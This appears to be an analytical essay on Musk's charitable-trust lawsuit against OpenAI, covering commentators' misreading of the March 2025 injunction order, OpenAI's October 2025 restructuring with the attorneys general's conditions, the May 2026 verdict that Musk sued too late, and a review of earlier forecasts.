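Lovely attributed the refusal to the possibility that Musk might not be entitled to sue. The judge, Lovely wrote, had found Musk's standing "uncertain at this preliminary stage" and would have considered the injunction justified if he clearly had it. Wiblin gave listeners of 80,000 Hours the same account. He described the toss-up as "all the standing question" and called it slightly boring and technical. He said the judge seemed "very sympathetic to Musk" on whether OpenAI was doing something objectionable.

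This is wrong. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found Musk's standing sufficient for the motion in footnote 11, which begins "Defendants also challenge plaintiffs' standing". The word "also" shows that standing was a separate argument from the one the judge had just decided in the main text, where she treated the existence of a trust as part of the merits. Even the passage Lovely offered as his key quotation begins with "if a trust was created" and doesn't mention who may sue.

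If the wrong person has sued, a better-placed plaintiff can bring the same claim and win. But if a judge doubts that, say, a village trust ever promised to keep a meadow open, a different plaintiff does not make it more likely that the trust made that promise.

The mistake also inflated expectations. Lovely quoted a former OpenAI employee who put the chance of the lawsuit succeeding, if Musk had standing, at "definitely over 75%", and thought 90% was not crazy. Gonzalez Rogers had accepted his standing for the purposes of the motion but still called the existence of a trust a toss-up. If that means 50%, Musk's chance on that claim could be no higher, because he would also have to prove a breach. With a hypothetical 80% chance of a breach given a trust, for example, it would be 40%.

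A judge ruling on an injunction would normally discuss the public interest, because it is one of the four Winter factors. The former employee read more into the discussion, arguing that courts usually decide cases on the narrowest ground available, so a judge who could have stopped at standing must have had a purpose in going further. But she could not have stopped there, because she had found standing sufficient.

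The mistake was easy to make because two of Musk's other requests did fail on standing, and his standing as a settlor on the trust claim also depends on whether a trust existed. Meyer correctly wrote that Musk would have no standing without a trust, but without one there would also be no breach of trust for anyone else to sue over.

Chan Loui agreed with Wiblin's account and gave a legal reason for it. She told 80,000 Hours that California law already treats a charity's assets as held in trust, so nobody needs Musk's emails to prove that a trust exists. In her view, the emails can only help show that he has a contractual interest that would let him sue, so the toss-up is about standing. She may be right about the law, and she said she found the judge's analysis confusing. But she and Wiblin presented this criticism of the order as a description of it.

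### The attorneys general

Lovely also wrote, incorrectly, that the judge had "repeatedly emphasized" that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had standing to challenge the conversion. The order mentions California's attorney general as a defendant, in the text of the self-dealing statute, and as the official who had not answered Musk's request for authorisation. None of these mentions is in the judge's discussion of the charitable trust. The order does not mention Delaware's attorney general.

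Both officials could already sue before the order. Dorff told Lovely that their standing came from statute and was "not a big statement". He thought it would be unusual for an attorney general to actually sue.

Wiblin suggested that the judge had written the order to get their attention, and Chan Loui called this "a very plausible reading". The start of the order provides a little evidence for it, because Gonzalez Rogers explained the early trial there as a way to address issues that were allegedly more urgent "in terms of public, not private, considerations". But Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in December 2024 telling the court that she was already reviewing the restructuring and would act if necessary. The brief gave Gonzalez Rogers an obvious opportunity to prod her, and she did not mention it.

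An attorney general's case could also be quite different from Musk's, because it could rest on OpenAI's founding documents instead of his emails. Dorff thought OpenAI would struggle to defend itself against such a case. He said a nonprofit is supposed to change its purpose only when the original one is "defunct", as the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, did after vaccines had largely defeated the disease. OpenAI's purpose of developing safe AI for everyone's benefit was plainly not defunct. Chan Loui expected OpenAI to reply that it was keeping its purpose and changing only its method, because it needed capital to reach advanced AI before less responsible developers did. Gonzalez Rogers had not considered either argument, so the order is poor evidence of how such a case would go.

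Chan Loui was less sure that the attorneys general had the money and staff for a lawsuit. If they did not act, she told 80,000 Hours, the court could let a "special interest" party sue in the charity's interest, perhaps a foundation concerned with AI safety. Courts rarely allow this, and they look for serious misconduct and charitable assets that would otherwise go unprotected. Wiblin called the possibility "a huge deal", but nothing in the order suggests it. Chan Loui also thought the attorneys general might negotiate conditions with OpenAI, and she said California had already asked for documents.

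## What happened to the claim after the order

Musk's charitable trust claim reached a jury in spring 2026, about six months later than Judge Gonzalez Rogers had offered to try it. By then OpenAI had finished restructuring, on terms that left the nonprofit in control. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached a trust.

### From an autumn trial to a spring one

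On 14 March 2025, the deadline for answering the judge's offer, the two sides jointly proposed a trial in December. *OpenAI and Musk agree to fast tracked trial over for-profit shift* (Tong and Nair, 2025), a Reuters story, reported that they had put off the question of whether a jury or the judge alone would decide the case. It also said the judge had "agreed to an expedited trial in the autumn", although the parties were only then telling her that they wanted one.

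At a hearing on 4 April, the judge set the trial for 16 March 2026 (Nayak and Metz, *Musk-Altman fight over OpenAI overhaul set for March trial*). She also put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). She had made this a condition of an early trial. Later reports, including Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026), gave the date as 30 March. In January 2026 she moved it again, to 27 April (Swift, 2026, *Musk, OpenAI for-profit dispute gets late April date for California jury trial*).

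The early trial also expanded beyond the trust and contract claims. The two sides proposed different lists of claims for the first phase, and the judge adopted OpenAI's, which included fraud and racketeering.

The delay mattered because OpenAI had a strong reason to finish restructuring in 2025. Nayak and Metz reported that SoftBank, the lead investor in a $40 billion funding round, could cut its share from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish by the end of the year. They warned that the trial might start after the restructuring was complete.

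### California's refusal and the May ruling

On 14 April the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refused Musk's request that it sue OpenAI or authorise him to sue on the state's behalf. Caitlin Noble, a senior lawyer in the office, wrote in a letter quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) that Musk apparently "seeks the charitable assets for his own use". She added that people who sue in the state's name generally have no personal stake in the result.

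Musk's lawyer replied that the attorney general's office had misunderstood the February bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. His lawyers also told the judge that the office's refusal to join the lawsuit was not final and that they might challenge it in state court, according to MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025). The bid had also counted against Musk in March, when Gonzalez Rogers wrote that it undermined his claim of irreparable harm. Bonta's office continued to review the restructuring on its own.

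On 1 May the judge ruled on the remaining motions to dismiss in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025). To survive a motion to dismiss, a plaintiff has to allege facts that would support a claim if they were true, which is much easier than meeting the test for an injunction. The judge kept the trust claim with a one-sentence reference to footnote 11 of the March order, where the claim had already survived.

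In March the judge had called it "debatable" whether the emails amounted to a contract or a charitable trust. She later held that they were not an express contract, meaning one stated in words, but she let Musk argue that the parties' conduct implied one. She also let his fraud claim proceed. She dismissed his claim of false advertising under California law because he had agreed to fund OpenAI before it made the public statements he complained of, and had helped to write them.

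The May ruling also helps clarify the disputed meaning of the toss-up. In it, Gonzalez Rogers recalled the toss-up as concerning "whether OpenAI made legally binding promises". This is a little broader than her March wording, which referred to the creation of a trust, but it is clearly about the merits. Lovely and Wiblin had taken the toss-up to be about Musk's standing.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had filed the fraud claim too late. It said the statute of limitations gave him three years to sue, starting in 2019, when Altman emailed him about the first for-profit entity. The judge answered that the email did not concern OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the centre of the alleged promises, and that she could not decide "on this record" whether the claim was late. She had not mentioned a filing deadline in the March order.

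### OpenAI changes its plan

On 5 May OpenAI dropped the central feature of its December 2024 proposal by deciding that the nonprofit would keep control of the for-profit subsidiary. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would still receive shares in it. OpenAI (2025) said it made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, but did not mention the lawsuit.

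Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, gave a similar account that October. OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both accounts are somewhat self-serving, since OpenAI had no wish to credit Musk and Jennings had reason to credit her own office. The approaching trial may have played some part, and Nayak and Metz had suggested in April that a firm date could influence the board. But there is no direct evidence that the March order caused the change, and the attorneys general had more immediate leverage because OpenAI needed them not to object. Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, nearly five months before the order.

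### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new corporation, a stake worth about $130 billion according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Microsoft held about 27%, and other shareholders held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In return, it gave up its claim to profits above the old caps.

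Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) set out his in a signed agreement with OpenAI, and most of them match Delaware's:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of an AI model. Its chair may not sit on the corporation's board.
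- OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change to the corporation's mission.

These terms are much better for the charity than the original plan, which would have made it an ordinary minority shareholder. Even critics of the restructuring accepted this. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement", though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The campaign doubted how much the nonprofit's control would mean in practice, because all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the corporation's board, and shareholders could also remove up to a third of that board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

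The agreement with California did not affect other lawsuits, so Musk could continue his. But OpenAI had closed the deal six months before his trial. An injunction in the broad terms he proposed would probably have covered the revised plan as well. Without one, he had to ask the court to undo a finished transaction, which his lawyers had warned would be "grievously costly".

An injunction lasting from March 2025 until the verdict would have made OpenAI miss SoftBank's deadline and put $10 billion of funding at risk over a claim that eventually failed.

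### The trial and the verdict

OpenAI and Microsoft again tried to avoid a trial, this time by moving for summary judgment. At a hearing on 7 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Bloomberg Law reported. She denied the motions eight days later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). In March, she ordered that jurors would also decide whether Musk had filed each claim in time (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 1*, 2026). She provided for nine jurors and gave Musk and OpenAI 24 hours each to present their cases.

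In April the judge divided the trial into one phase on liability and another, if needed, on remedies, and limited the jury to an advisory role, as the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* explained. An advisory jury's verdict guides the judge but does not bind her.

On 24 April, three days before jury selection, the judge agreed to Musk's request to cut the case from 26 claims to two, Fortune (2026) reported. The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense. After both sides had spent a year preparing a wider case, the trial would be close to the narrow one she had offered in March 2025. Musk wanted up to $134 billion, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also asked the court to restore OpenAI's nonprofit status and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs.

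The trial lasted three weeks. Altman and OpenAI argued that no one had ever promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not control the company. On 18 May the jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the deadline to sue, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding that day and dismissed his claims.

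Because a claim filed too late fails even if everything in it is true, the jurors did not need to decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. The judge did not decide either question.

It was odd for the claim to fail for being late, because Musk had first used it to try to stop something that had not happened yet. OpenAI published its restructuring plan in December 2024, four months after he sued in federal court, so his objection to the plan was hardly late. But his case at trial also covered the billions that OpenAI took from Microsoft, starting in 2019. Under a three-year deadline like the one OpenAI had invoked against the fraud claim, a lawsuit filed on 5 August 2024 would be late if the three years began before 5 August 2021. The jurors presumably thought Musk had known enough to sue years earlier.

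Musk announced an appeal. He would first have to overturn the finding on the deadline, and a court would then have to decide whether a trust existed. The trial did not cover xAI's antitrust claims, which the judge had put on hold in April 2025.

Some headlines on the verdict, like those of March 2025, made Musk's claim look weaker on the merits than the court had found it to be. Tabios (2026) wrote under the headline *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, which is true but suggests that the jurors disbelieved Musk's story. In 2025 the Associated Press had left out the court's view that the claim was a toss-up, but it was clearer about why Musk lost at the verdict, adding in its headline that his lawsuit "was not filed on time".

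### How the forecasts of March 2025 turned out

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Lovely: the order could derail the restructuring | OpenAI abandoned its original plan, but credited civic leaders and the attorneys general, and completed a revised one |
| Dorff: a pending trial would be "a pretty big impediment" to moving quickly | OpenAI finished six months before the trial |
| Dorff: an attorney general would be unlikely to sue | Correct: both agreed not to object |
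| Chan Loui: the attorneys general might negotiate conditions | Correct |
| Piedmont Exedra: Musk's lawyers could question OpenAI's leaders under oath | Correct, though in 2026: Altman and Brockman both testified |
| Toberoff: a jury would confirm that Altman knowingly took charitable money | The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late |

Chan Loui and Dorff's most accurate predictions were about the attorneys general, whose powers did not depend on the order. The forecasts of the trial's effect on OpenAI were less accurate, partly because they were based on an autumn trial date. Lovely had pointed to an October 2026 deadline in the investors' terms, but OpenAI completed its restructuring about a year before then.

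The boldest forecast came from the former OpenAI employee who put the lawsuit's chance of success at "definitely over 75%" if Musk had standing. The judge accepted Musk's standing for the injunction motion and later sent his claim to trial, so the condition was met at least to that extent. Musk lost, but one loss does not refute the forecast, because an outcome with a 75% chance should still fail to happen a quarter of the time.

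The estimate was still too high given what was known in March 2025, because whether a trust existed was a toss-up. Musk had to prove a trust and a breach, and also avoid having his claim barred by the filing deadline. If those three steps were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 91% to give him 75% overall. The judge's own estimate remains untested because the case ended without a decision on whether there was a trust.
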